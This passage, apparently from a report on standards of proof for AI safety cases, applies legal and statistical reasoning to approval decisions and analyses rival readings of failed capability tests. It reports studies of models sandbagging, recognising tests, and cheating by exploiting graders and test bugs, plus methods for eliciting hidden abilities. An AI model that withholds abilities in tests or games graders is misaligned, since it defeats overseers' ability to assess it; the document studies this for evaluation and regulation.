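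Schwartz and Sober calculate how large this remainder has to be when the conjunction problem arises. If a plaintiff proves two independent elements to a probability of 0.60 each, her whole case has a probability of 0.36. Her explanation is better than the defendant's only if the defendant's has a probability of no more than about 0.35, which leaves nearly 0.30 for explanations nobody has presented. With three such elements, the remainder is nearly 0.60. If most of it favours the defendant, courts that ignore it will often reach the wrong verdict.

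Pardo has answered that no plaintiff could disprove every other way the world could have been. Supporters might also argue that nobody knows which side the missing explanations favour, so jurors may as well ignore them. But Pardo and Allen let jurors construct explanations that neither party has offered. Schwartz and Sober accept that this makes the theory a better description of trials, but it also brings the theory closer to the 0.5 threshold it was meant to replace. The more of the missing explanations jurors consider, the closer they come to comparing the plaintiff's case with everything that contradicts it, as the threshold requires.

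Ignoring the missing explanations is harder to justify in a safety case than in court. In court, they could favour either side, since a driver might have been negligent in some way that nobody argued. In the three-route example, the 0.612 already includes every account on which A, B and C are all true. Every other account leaves at least one route open, so it counts against the developer. Counting all the rivals doesn't make the task impossible, because the developer only has to show that their total probability is small, not disprove each one. Many are too far-fetched to add much to the total.

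Once the reviewer counts combined and missing rivals, relative plausibility sets the same pass mark as a whole-case threshold. It still helps the reviewer think of rivals and judge how well each one explains the evidence, which the reviewer needs to do before trusting any figure for the whole case.

### What judges tell juries to compare

Allen and Pardo present their theory mainly as a description of what courts already do. In their survey of model jury instructions, Schwartz and Sober also checked whether judges tell jurors to compare the parties' cases or to apply a probability threshold.

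| Instruction | Civil (47 jurisdictions) | Criminal (45 jurisdictions) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the two sides | 17 | 0 |
| Sets a probability threshold | 21 | Not reported |
| Ambiguous | 9 | Not reported |

California's civil instruction sets a threshold by requiring a party to persuade the jury that what it must prove is "more likely to be true than not true". Arizona's begins in much the same way but adds that the evidence for the party with the burden of proof must outweigh the opposing evidence, so Schwartz and Sober count it as comparative. The closest thing to a comparative instruction they found in criminal cases was an instruction in three jurisdictions to "compare and consider" the evidence.

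The figure of 17 may overstate the support for the theory. Weighing the evidence on each side is different from comparing two explanations, and a juror could follow Arizona's instruction without considering what story either party tells. Allen's test for criminal cases is whether any plausible story of innocence remains, not which side has the better story, so the absence of comparative instructions in those cases is less damaging to the theory than it looks. But Schwartz and Sober give a reason for the absence that also matters for safety cases. The law doesn't require a criminal defendant to present a case, so jurors may have nothing to compare with the prosecution's.

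### When the best explanation is a poor one

The best explanation on a list may still be improbable. Philosophers call this the bad lot problem. Dahlman connects it with the use of "plausible" to mean "front-runner", where people call a hypothesis plausible only because the others they considered are even less probable.

Suppose a safety case depends on three independent claims, each with a probability of 0.55. The probability that all three are true is about 0.166. Each combination with exactly one false claim has a probability of about 0.136, and the others are less likely still, so the developer's account is the most probable of the eight possible combinations. If a reviewer approved the model for that reason, there would be an 83% chance that at least one claim is false.

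Courts can tolerate this problem more easily than regulators can. A civil court usually has to decide between the parties on the evidence they bring, and can't send them away for a year to collect more. A regulator can refuse approval now and invite the developer to return with better evidence, so it has little reason to accept an explanation merely because nobody has yet thought of a better one.

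Dahlman distinguishes probable explanations from robust ones. A judgement is robust if further evidence is unlikely to change it. Two developers might both persuade a reviewer that "all true" has a probability of 0.80, one with years of records and the other with a two-week pilot. The second judgement is less robust because the next month's records could easily overturn it. A reviewer who reports only the probability would leave out this difference, which is the best reason to ask the second developer to wait.

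### Eliminating doubts one at a time

Safety engineers have a similar method called eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Engineers start with a claim, such as that a light will turn on when someone uses the switch, and list reasons it might be false, such as a defective bulb or a lack of power. Confidence in the claim grows as they eliminate these reasons, which are called defeaters.

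The method distinguishes defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even though the evidence is sound.

In the three-route example, "a thief copied the weights" would rebut claim B and is also a rival explanation of the evidence. "The access logs are incomplete" would undermine the evidence for B, but it isn't a rival explanation, because the logs could be incomplete even if nobody stole anything. A reviewer who compares only complete explanations could miss this problem.

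Schwartz and Sober use a hypothetical lawsuit to make the same point about trials. A man says a drug called Reactin caused his stroke. The manufacturer offers no other cause and doesn't even claim that the drug is harmless. It argues only that his experts used an unreliable method, and the jury may decide in the manufacturer's favour for that reason. Schwartz and Sober think calling this defence the best explanation of the stroke stretches the word "explanation". The defence in effect covers every other possible cause, so the jury compares the man's story with everything that contradicts it.

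Eliminative argumentation is stricter than relative plausibility in one respect, because it treats any defeater an engineer has not eliminated as a gap in the argument, however improbable the defeater is. Under relative plausibility, a developer can succeed while a serious rival explanation remains, as long as its own account is far enough ahead. Allen's criminal test is somewhere between the two, because it tolerates rivals that are possible but not plausible.

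Goodenough and his colleagues express confidence as the number of defeaters that engineers have eliminated out of the number they identified, such as eight out of ten. They took this idea from the Baconian probability that Cohen proposed for courts. Eight out of ten is not a probability of 0.8, since the two remaining defeaters may be the most serious. In the three-route example, removing all doubt about any one claim would give a count of one out of three, but the probability of "all true" would depend on which claim it was. If the developer withdrew the less restricted access, claim C would be certain. That would remove the four rivals in which C is false and raise the probability to 0.765, enough to pass a threshold of 0.75. Removing all doubt about A instead would raise it only to 0.72, and removing all doubt about B only to 0.68.

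### Who supplies the rivals

A defendant in a civil trial has a strong motive to look for rival explanations and can legally compel the plaintiff to hand over evidence. A safety case has no opposing party by default, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The developer knows better than anyone how its system might fail, but it benefits if the reviewer considers only a few weak rivals. If the developer could choose "all three claims are false" as the only rival, its safety case would start out favored 204 to 1.

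The regulator could require the developer to describe the most probable way each claim could be false, and then pay outsiders to find something worse. This resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0. The outsiders would need access to the raw records, not just the developer's summary. In the pilot with the busy account, someone who saw only "no misuse reported" would have had no reason to think of a stolen account.

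Lazic suggests allowing for incomplete evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. Suppose the evidence a developer discloses is 16 times as probable if every route is closed as it would be if one were open. A reviewer who thinks important records are missing might use a power of 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 4. Lazic admits that the right power may be hard to determine. If the disclosed evidence were unfavourable, the adjustment would also change a ratio of 1 to 16 into 1 to 4, so a developer with bad results would look better for having withheld records. A reviewer should therefore use it only to discount evidence that favours the developer.

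The developer has the burden of proof, so a reviewer shouldn't accept its case just because nobody has presented a rival explanation. The reviewer should also be free to reject the case by showing that the evidence is unreliable, as the manufacturer of Reactin could, without having to say which route is open.

Even a diligent search will miss some rival explanations, so the reviewer should set aside some probability for those nobody has thought of. For example, a 0.10 chance of a fourth route would lower the odds against all rivals together from 1.6 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. A developer that wants the reviewer to set aside less can give outsiders its records and enough time to search them.

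## Rival readings of AI evaluation results

Suppose a developer gives a model a set of dangerous tasks, such as attacking a simulated computer network, and the model fails all of them. The developer offers this as evidence that the model can't give serious help with cyberattacks. Four explanations fit the result:

- Inability: the model can't do the tasks.
- Weak elicitation: the model could do them, but the testers didn't bring the ability out.
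- Withholding: the model could do them, but it recognises the test and performs worse than it would elsewhere. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.
- Faulty tests: the tasks don't measure the dangerous ability, or the scoring counts successes as failures.

The developer can conclude from the failed tasks that the AI lacks the ability only if three further claims are all true. The table shows which of these claims each explanation would falsify.

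| Explanation | Claim it falsifies | Does the model have the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | None | No |
| Weak elicitation | The testers drew out what the model can do | Yes |
| Withholding | The model does as well in tests as in use | Yes |
| Faulty tests | The tasks and scoring measure the dangerous ability | Unknown |

If the tests are faulty, the model may still lack the ability, but the developer has no evidence that it does.

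The developer in the three-route example admits that its model is capable, so it doesn't claim inability. But claim A, that the public safeguards hold, has the same weakness as a claim of inability if it rests on a red team's failure to get harmful answers. Poor prompts, a model that recognized the test, or a faulty grader could also explain that failure. A developer who wrongly concluded that its model was incapable might never have made claims A, B and C, and all three routes could be open.

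### Why repeating the test adds little

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours one explanation over another. Suppose a model that lacks the ability would fail every task with probability 0.95, and a model that has it but withholds it would do so with probability 0.90. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the reviewer considered inability four times as probable as withholding before the test, failure on every task raises this to about 4.2 times. Ignoring other explanations, the probability of inability rises from 0.80 to about 0.81.

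The test is still useful evidence against the possibility that the model has the ability and uses it freely. If such a model would fail every task with a probability of only 0.01, the result favours inability over that possibility by 95 to 1. A developer can truthfully call this strong evidence, and a reviewer might not notice that it is almost no evidence that the model isn't withholding the ability.

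If repeated runs were independent, ten would raise the probability of inability to about 0.87, and 29 would raise it to 0.95. But the runs are probably not independent. A model that withheld its ability throughout the first run would probably do so again, so a second run would barely change the probability of inability. Weak prompts or a faulty grader would probably also affect every run in the same way. Even a thousand more runs would mostly confirm the undisputed fact that the model fails this test.

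### One set of attempts, three scores

In June 2026, the testing organisation METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended mainly on how METR scored cheating (METR, 2026). METR tested the model on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

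METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
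| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to do it honestly. Scoring all such attempts as failures could therefore understate the model's ability, and scoring them all as successes could overstate it. Leaving the attempts out avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, whether the model passed would have depended on the scoring rule.

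METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far more capable than existing ones. It was reasonable to turn to a different kind of evidence, although OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores.

METR also took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR might worry more about a later model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low number of incidents fits both a well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour. METR thinks that telling these apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't get in an ordinary test before release.

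### Models that recognise tests

To withhold an ability only in tests, a model must be able to tell tests from ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of an experimental training run from the development of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training. As training progressed, the model more often stated in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI reported in a March 2026 follow-up that the rate on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

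The rate stayed at zero on capability tests. Since dangerous tasks are capability tests, the 20.6% figure is weaker evidence of withholding on them than it first appears. But the follow-up also found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased on both kinds of test. In one scenario, researchers told the model that a score above a set level would block its deployment. In that scenario, the released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% late in the experimental run. The scenario tests for deliberate underperformance, so it bears directly on failed capability tests.

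Recognising a test also seems to affect a model's behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they inserted them. Hobbhahn also asks how far anyone can trust the other 80% of answers when 20% mention a test, since the model may have recognised the test without saying so.

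Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open models recognise tests without saying so. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probe scored above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of recognising a test, and the probe's rating of a prompt barely predicted which answers did. A model's silence is therefore poor evidence that it took a test for ordinary use. However, the probe may partly detect differences in style, because benchmark questions don't read like users' conversations.

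Models can also recognise tests fairly well when researchers ask them to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. Their AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These figures don't show how often recognition affects results, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the question unprompted. They also measure the models' ability accurately only if the models answered honestly. Li and colleagues want developers to publish such scores beside their test results, so that a safety case can account for how recognisable each test was.

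### Recognition can make a model look worse

Models can behave worse when they recognise a test, though reviewers may expect them to behave better. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real programming sessions. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions.

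The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized that they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched tests to real sessions only approximately. If the pattern is real, a reviewer who took the test score at face value could wrongly reject a model that heeds warnings well enough in use.

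A small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable models supports the opposite reading. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. In most of peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 had also cheated on almost none of the tasks, which at first looked like honesty, but in other tasks it seemed to exploit weak graders about as often as another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. peralice, who had spent only a couple of days on the work, calls the findings very tentative. The design is still good, because the added line changes what the model has reason to believe about the task but not how hard the task is.

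Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 used readings of the model's internal states. In 43% of transcripts, these readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a reviewer knows that the audit results need correcting but not in which direction or by how much.

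### Evidence that separates the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, testers need evidence that would look different depending on which one is true. The table shows the results a reviewer might expect from three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Inability | Weak elicitation | Withholding | Faulty tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores after training on correct solutions | Stay low | Rise | Rise | Depends on the fault |
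| Scores when outsiders use their own tasks and methods | Stay low | May rise | Probably stay low | May rise |
| Internal signs that the model is holding back | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |

None of the three distinguishes all four explanations, and each is less reliable in practice than the table suggests.

Training on a few correct solutions is the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden ability, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested it in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. A blue team, which didn't know which two, spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing the models'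 activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

Training was much better at bringing out the hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. A single correct demonstration restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. Suppose a model that lacked the ability has a 0.80 probability of still failing every task after such training, and a model that was withholding it has a 0.05 probability. Continued failure has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises the reviewer's odds in favour of inability from 4:1 to 64:1. If the model passes any task, the odds fall to about 0.84:1, so the reviewer can't tell whether it had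 been withholding the ability or learned it during training.

A reviewer judging an inability claim may not need to know why the model failed earlier. If one worked example is enough for the model to do a dangerous task, nobody should rely on the claim that it can't.

The red team trained its models to underperform unless a password was present, and Taylor and colleagues warn that their method may work less well on models that withhold abilities for reasons of their own. Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, and the exercise was too small to estimate error rates. Training on other tasks, where the model hadn't been underperforming, didn't work. Testers therefore need correct solutions to the kind of task they are testing, and they may not have any for the most dangerous tasks.

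Internal activations can provide more direct evidence. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded how a model's activations differed when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They then set part of the underperforming model's activations to the values found in honest answers. In eleven models trained to underperform, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance without retraining. Random edits recovered none of it, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the improvement.

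Le and colleagues had honest answers from each model for comparison, which an auditor who has only seen a model fail would lack. Edits fitted to one way of producing underperformance didn't transfer to another, and the method failed on a harder type of locked model. In the auditing game, probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagging model but also flagged models that merely had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Neither a positive nor a negative probe reading should settle the matter, though a positive one is a reason to investigate.

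Outside replication is most useful for catching weak elicitation and faulty tests, provided the outsiders have good access and use their own prompts, tasks and grader. METR, for example, could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which helps testers notice cheating that a score alone would not reveal. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, though it warns the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

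### When several explanations remain

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a document called a Validity Case for claims that rest on ambiguous evidence. Mukundan and colleagues wrote it for AI systems that draw conclusions about people, such as whether a job applicant will stay with an employer, so using it for dangerous capabilities goes beyond what they proposed.

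They point out that if two explanations give the same probability to everything anyone can observe, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and more data of the same kind will never change it. They use the example of an epidemic, where the number of recorded cases depends on both how many people are infected and how many infections doctors detect. A thousand recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. Similarly, a low test score could come from a weak model or from a capable one that showed little of its ability.

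A Validity Case therefore has to state and justify the assumptions that exclude other explanations. For the failed dangerous tasks, the developer would have to state that the tasks and scoring are sound, that the testers drew out the model's ability and that the model didn't deliberately underperform. It would then need evidence for each assumption. Mukundan and colleagues don't let an average score hide a serious weakness in one area behind strength in another.

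If several credible explanations remain, the assessor asks whether the same action would be justified under each of them. Releasing the model without safeguards would be justified only if it lacks the ability. Releasing it behind safeguards strong enough for a capable model could be justified under all four explanations, so the assessor could approve that release without knowing which is true. This is because either inability or effective mitigation can support the safety case. The safeguards still need their own evidence. A model's refusals in tests are weak evidence if it may behave differently elsewhere, so the developer would have to rely more on filters, monitoring and other measures that don't depend on the model's cooperation.

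The same question helps with METR's measurement. If a regulator would make the same decision at 11, 71 and 270 hours, nobody has to settle how to score cheating. If the decision would change, the regulator can ask for better evidence or approve a narrower use, but can't simply adopt the most convenient figure.

In hiring, Mukundan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the employer, so uncertainty must not count as proof of a fault in the applicant. In a safety case, uncertainty counts against the developer. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that Validity Cases improve decisions.

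The proposal depends heavily on which explanations count as credible. If every conceivable explanation counts, no developer could rely on inability, because a sufficiently well-hidden ability would fit any test result. A regulator with a whole-case threshold could set explanations aside only if their combined probability stayed within the doubt it allows. At odds of 64 to 1 against withholding, for example, its probability is about 0.015. A regulator that requires 0.95 overall could set withholding aside, but would have only 0.035 left for weak elicitation, faulty tests and every other way the case might fail.

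## How each rule divides errors between developers and regulators

After a false refusal, the developer loses revenue and would-be users go without the model's help. In the three-route example, these users include the security firms in claim C, which may have wanted to use the model to defend their clients. A false approval defeats the purpose of having a regulator, and the harm falls mostly on people who took no part in the review.

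Regulators are also more likely to learn of a false approval than a false refusal. If an attacker uses an approved model, investigators may trace the attack back to it. Hardly anyone finds out that a refused model would have been safe, because nobody gets to use it. But a developer knows what it lost from a refusal and has the means to complain, while the people a false approval will harm don't yet know they will be harmed.

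### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose a false refusal costs one unit, a false approval costs *K* units, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the reviewer's confidence that all the necessary claims are true. Approving the case has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*, and refusing it has an expected cost of *p*. Approval is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*K* < *p*.

This is the comparison of "all true" with all its rivals together, with *K* as the required odds, so it gives the same kind of threshold:

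*p* > *K*/(*K* + 1).

| How many times as bad a false approval is (*K*) | Confidence the whole case must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

A regulator who demands odds of 3 to 1 therefore treats a false approval as three times as bad as a false refusal, perhaps without realizing it. In the three-route example the odds are about 1.58 to 1, so approval makes sense only if a false approval is less than 1.58 times as bad as a false refusal.

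Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, took a similar approach to generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name ones. He argued that judging whether a copy is equivalent to the original involves a decision as well as inference. His method gave seriously different results from the usual significance tests.

*K* is hard to choose. A false claim doesn't always lead to harm, so *K* has to be an average over the possible outcomes. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as a false refusal, but only one false approval in 10,000 leads to it and the others do little damage, *K* is about 100. *K* also depends on how long a refusal lasts. If *K* would be 3 for a permanent refusal, but the developer can return within months and loses only a tenth as much, *K* rises to 30 and the threshold to about 0.97.

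A single *K* also hides differences between the claims. Suppose failed safeguards would cost 2 units, customer misuse 1, and stolen weights 10, because nobody can recall them. If these costs add up when several routes are open, approving the three-route example has an expected cost of

0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.5 units,

however the claims depend on one another. Refusing it has an expected cost of 0.612 units if they are independent, so the regulator should refuse. Claim B accounts for two-thirds of the expected harm, although the reviewer is more confident in B than in A or C. A reviewer who looked only for the weakest claim would have told the developer to improve its customer vetting.

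Developers have their own *K*. A developer loses all the revenue when a regulator wrongly refuses its model, but bears only part of the harm when a regulator wrongly approves it. If a false approval is half as bad for the developer as a false refusal, its *K* is 0.5, and it would release the model at any confidence above one third. At a confidence of 0.612, this developer would release the model and a regulator with a *K* of 3 would refuse it, though both had calculated correctly. Since frontier companies mostly decide for themselves whether to deploy, the decision usually depends on the developer's *K*.

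### A thousand cases like the three-route example

Suppose a well-calibrated reviewer judges 1,000 safety cases, each with three independent claims, and assigns those claims confidences of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80. All three claims are true in 612 cases, and at least one is false in the other 388. The table shows the outcomes under each rule. The last two columns give the total loss, in units of one false refusal.

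| Rule | Decision | False approvals | False refusals | Cost if *K* = 1 | Cost if *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim at least 0.75 | Approve | 388 | 0 | 388 | 1,164 |
| At least 3 to 1 over the best single rival | Approve | 388 | 0 | 388 | 1,164 |
| Whole case at least 0.75 | Refuse | 0 | 612 | 612 | 612 |
| At least 3 to 1 over all rivals together | Refuse | 0 | 612 | 612 | 612 |
| Doubts add up to at most 0.25 | Refuse | 0 | 612 | 612 | 612 |

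If a false approval is three times as bad as a false refusal, the rules that approve these cases are almost twice as bad as the rules that refuse them. If the errors are equally bad (*K* = 1), the rules that refuse are worse, because the regulator should have set the whole-case threshold at 0.50. A whole-case threshold protects the public from the conjunction problem, but if a regulator sets it too high, false refusals harm developers and users.

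The figure of 612 assumes that the claims are independent. Under other assumptions about dependence, between 550 and 800 of the 1,000 cases would have no false claims, so the odds in favour of "all true" could range from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1. A regulator with a *K* above 4 should refuse these cases, and one with a *K* below 1.2 should approve them. Only regulators with a *K* between those values need to investigate the dependence.

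Each rule produces only one kind of error in the table because all the cases are alike. Suppose instead that 500 are like the three-route example and 500 are stronger, with three independent claims at 0.95 each and a joint probability of about 0.857. A regulator who requires 0.75 for each claim approves all 1,000 and makes about 265 false approvals. A regulator who requires 0.75 for the whole case approves only the stronger 500, and makes about 71 false approvals and 306 false refusals. If each false approval counts as much as three false refusals (*K* = 3), the weighted total is roughly 800 for the first regulator and 520 for the second.

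Calibration may be the least realistic assumption. If each claim in the three-route example were true ten percentage points less often than the reviewer thought, the probability that all three were true would be 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.42. Approving 1,000 such cases would then produce 580 false approvals instead of 388.

### Why the harm may be small in court

Allen and Lively count errors in lawsuits the same way. If a plaintiff proves two independent elements to a probability of 0.6 each, the probability that both are true is only 0.36. Over many such cases, about 64% of verdicts for the plaintiff would be wrong, and all of those errors would fall on defendants who deserved to win. In a safety review, the developer carries the burden of proof as the plaintiff does, so the errors would fall on the public.

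Allen and Lively nevertheless think the conjunction problem probably does little harm in real trials. Part of their argument is that nobody can say what an element's probability of 0.6 means. Courts almost never have statistics on how often an element is true given all the evidence in a case. To work out the probability in any other reliable way, a plaintiff would have to consider every possible alternative. In their example, even DNA evidence of who fathered a child would have to allow for the possibility that the man is one of quintuplets. If courts demanded such probabilities, plaintiffs could hardly ever win, and their burden would be too heavy instead of too light. Allen and Lively wonder in a footnote whether these opposite errors might cancel out, but they don't rely on it.

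The other part concerns how lawyers conduct trials. Before a trial, each side has to disclose its evidence and theories to the other, and they drop many possible disputes. By the time they reach the jury, their stories usually differ in only a few facts. In a contract case, they may agree about how they made the contract and disagree only about whether one of them broke it. If the jury has just one uncertain fact to decide, it doesn't have several probabilities to multiply together.

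The argument about the meaning of probabilities partly applies to safety cases. A reviewer's 0.90 for claim B is a judgement, like a juror's. But testers can measure some failure rates, and errors accumulate even when the exact figures are in doubt, as Allen and Lively themselves argued against Cohen's alternative to ordinary probability.

The argument about trials applies less well to safety cases, because claims A, B and C don't form one story and a safety case has no opposing party by default. A defendant who doesn't contest an element bears the consequences, but if a reviewer doesn't contest claim B, the weights are no safer and the people at risk have conceded nothing. Even if a regulator paid outsiders to argue against approval, three claims might remain in dispute, and the reviewer would still have to combine them.

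### Passing every test

Statisticians use an intersection-union test for claims that must all be true. It starts by assuming that at least one claim is false. The developer must pass a separate test of each claim, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a false claim. If the developer passes every test, the regulator accepts all the claims.

The chance of a false approval is then also at most 5%. Suppose only claim C is false. The developer wins approval only if C passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and A and B pass too. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of passing a true claim, the chance of a false approval is 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 3.2%. If all three claims are false, it is about 1 in 8,000. The 5% limit holds even if the tests are not independent.

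The regulator therefore doesn't need to divide the 5% among the tests, which it would have to do to limit the chance of any false result. With the clean-trial method, each claim then needs 299 trials instead of 408. *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* describes the same "all-or-none" rule for drug trials, where each test uses the full significance level.

Requiring every claim to pass its test makes developers whose claims are all true more likely to fail. A test's power is its chance of detecting a true effect. If three independent tests each have 80% power, a developer with three true claims passes all of them with probability 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 51%. Out of 1,000 such developers, about 488 would fail. For 80% of them to pass all three tests, each test would need about 93% power.

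Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, describe this trade-off for a product that must meet several standards of efficacy and safety. They say that requiring the product to meet every standard protects consumers, but that testing each requirement separately often has poor power to identify good products. For two independent tests, they offer a rule that keeps the false approval rate at 5% and passes more good products. The rule uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as strong as those observed if a claim were false, so a smaller one is stronger evidence for the claim.

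The ordinary method passes a product only if both p-values are at most 0.05. The new rule also passes a product when both fall between 0.05 and 0.10, or both between 0.10 and 0.15, and so on up to 0.50. A product with p-values of 0.48 and 0.49 would pass, while one with 0.01 and 0.06 would fail. The rule is mathematically correct, but a regulator would probably struggle to defend those decisions to either developer. Saikali and Berger acknowledge that the ordinary method is the most powerful one that never turns a pass into a failure when the evidence gets stronger.

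### What drug regulators do about lost power

Drug regulators have long dealt with this problem in trials with co-primary endpoints, where a drug must succeed on every one of several measured outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of migraine treatments. One approach counts a drug as effective only if more patients are free of pain after two hours and more are free of their most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Similarly, trials of a combination vaccine usually aim to show that it works against each disease it targets.

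If a trial has two independent co-primary endpoints with 80% power each, its chance of success on both is 64%. Some people have suggested compensating by raising the allowed false-positive rate for each endpoint from 5% to 6% or 7%. The FDA calls this unacceptable because it would weaken the evidence about disease features that are all critical. It recommends larger trials and advises developers to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints.

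Larger trials make patients less likely to miss out on a good drug, but the company has to pay for the extra participants. In an example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?*, a trial with 80% power needs 64 participants per group for one endpoint and 83 for two co-primary endpoints, about 30% more. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* notes that regulators require success on several endpoints even for some rare diseases, where a large enough trial may be impossible.

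AI developers could pay for more attempts to defeat the safeguards when testing claim A. But nobody can test claims B and C hundreds of times, so for those claims developers would be more like a company studying a rare disease.

The clean-trial method can be especially hard on safe developers, because a single harmful answer fails the test. A model with a true rate of harmful answers of 0.1%, one-tenth of a 1% limit, has only about a 74% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If three necessary claims each rested on an independent test like this, with the same true rate, the developer would pass all three only about 41% of the time. Longer tests that tolerate a few failures would help, but the developer would have to pay for the extra trials.

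When one success out of several is enough, the public bears more of the risk. The FDA calculates that if a drug has no effect and each of three independent endpoints has a 2.5% chance of falsely showing a benefit, the chance that at least one will is about 7%. With ten endpoints, it is about 22%. Regulators therefore have to tighten the tests when any one claim is enough, but not when all the claims must be true. This is another reason for a developer to state whether its case depends on all of its claims or only one.

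### Why a 5% error rate isn't 95% confidence

Under the intersection-union test, the developer must pass a separate test for each claim, and the overall error rate doesn't grow with the number of claims. This is compatible with the conjunction problem, which concerns the reviewer's confidence that every claim is true. That confidence also depends on how many good and bad cases developers submit.

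Suppose developers submit 1,000 cases, each with three independent claims, and half of the claims are true. Each test passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones.

| | Cases | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 125 | 64 |
| At least one claim false | 875 | 13 |
| Total | 1,000 | 77 |

Only about 1.5% of cases with at least one false claim are approved, well below the 5% limit. But about 17% of approved cases have at least one false claim. After a case passes, the reviewer should assign a probability of about 0.94 to each claim being true and about 0.83 to all three being true. Both probabilities are higher than before the tests, but there is still a gap between them.

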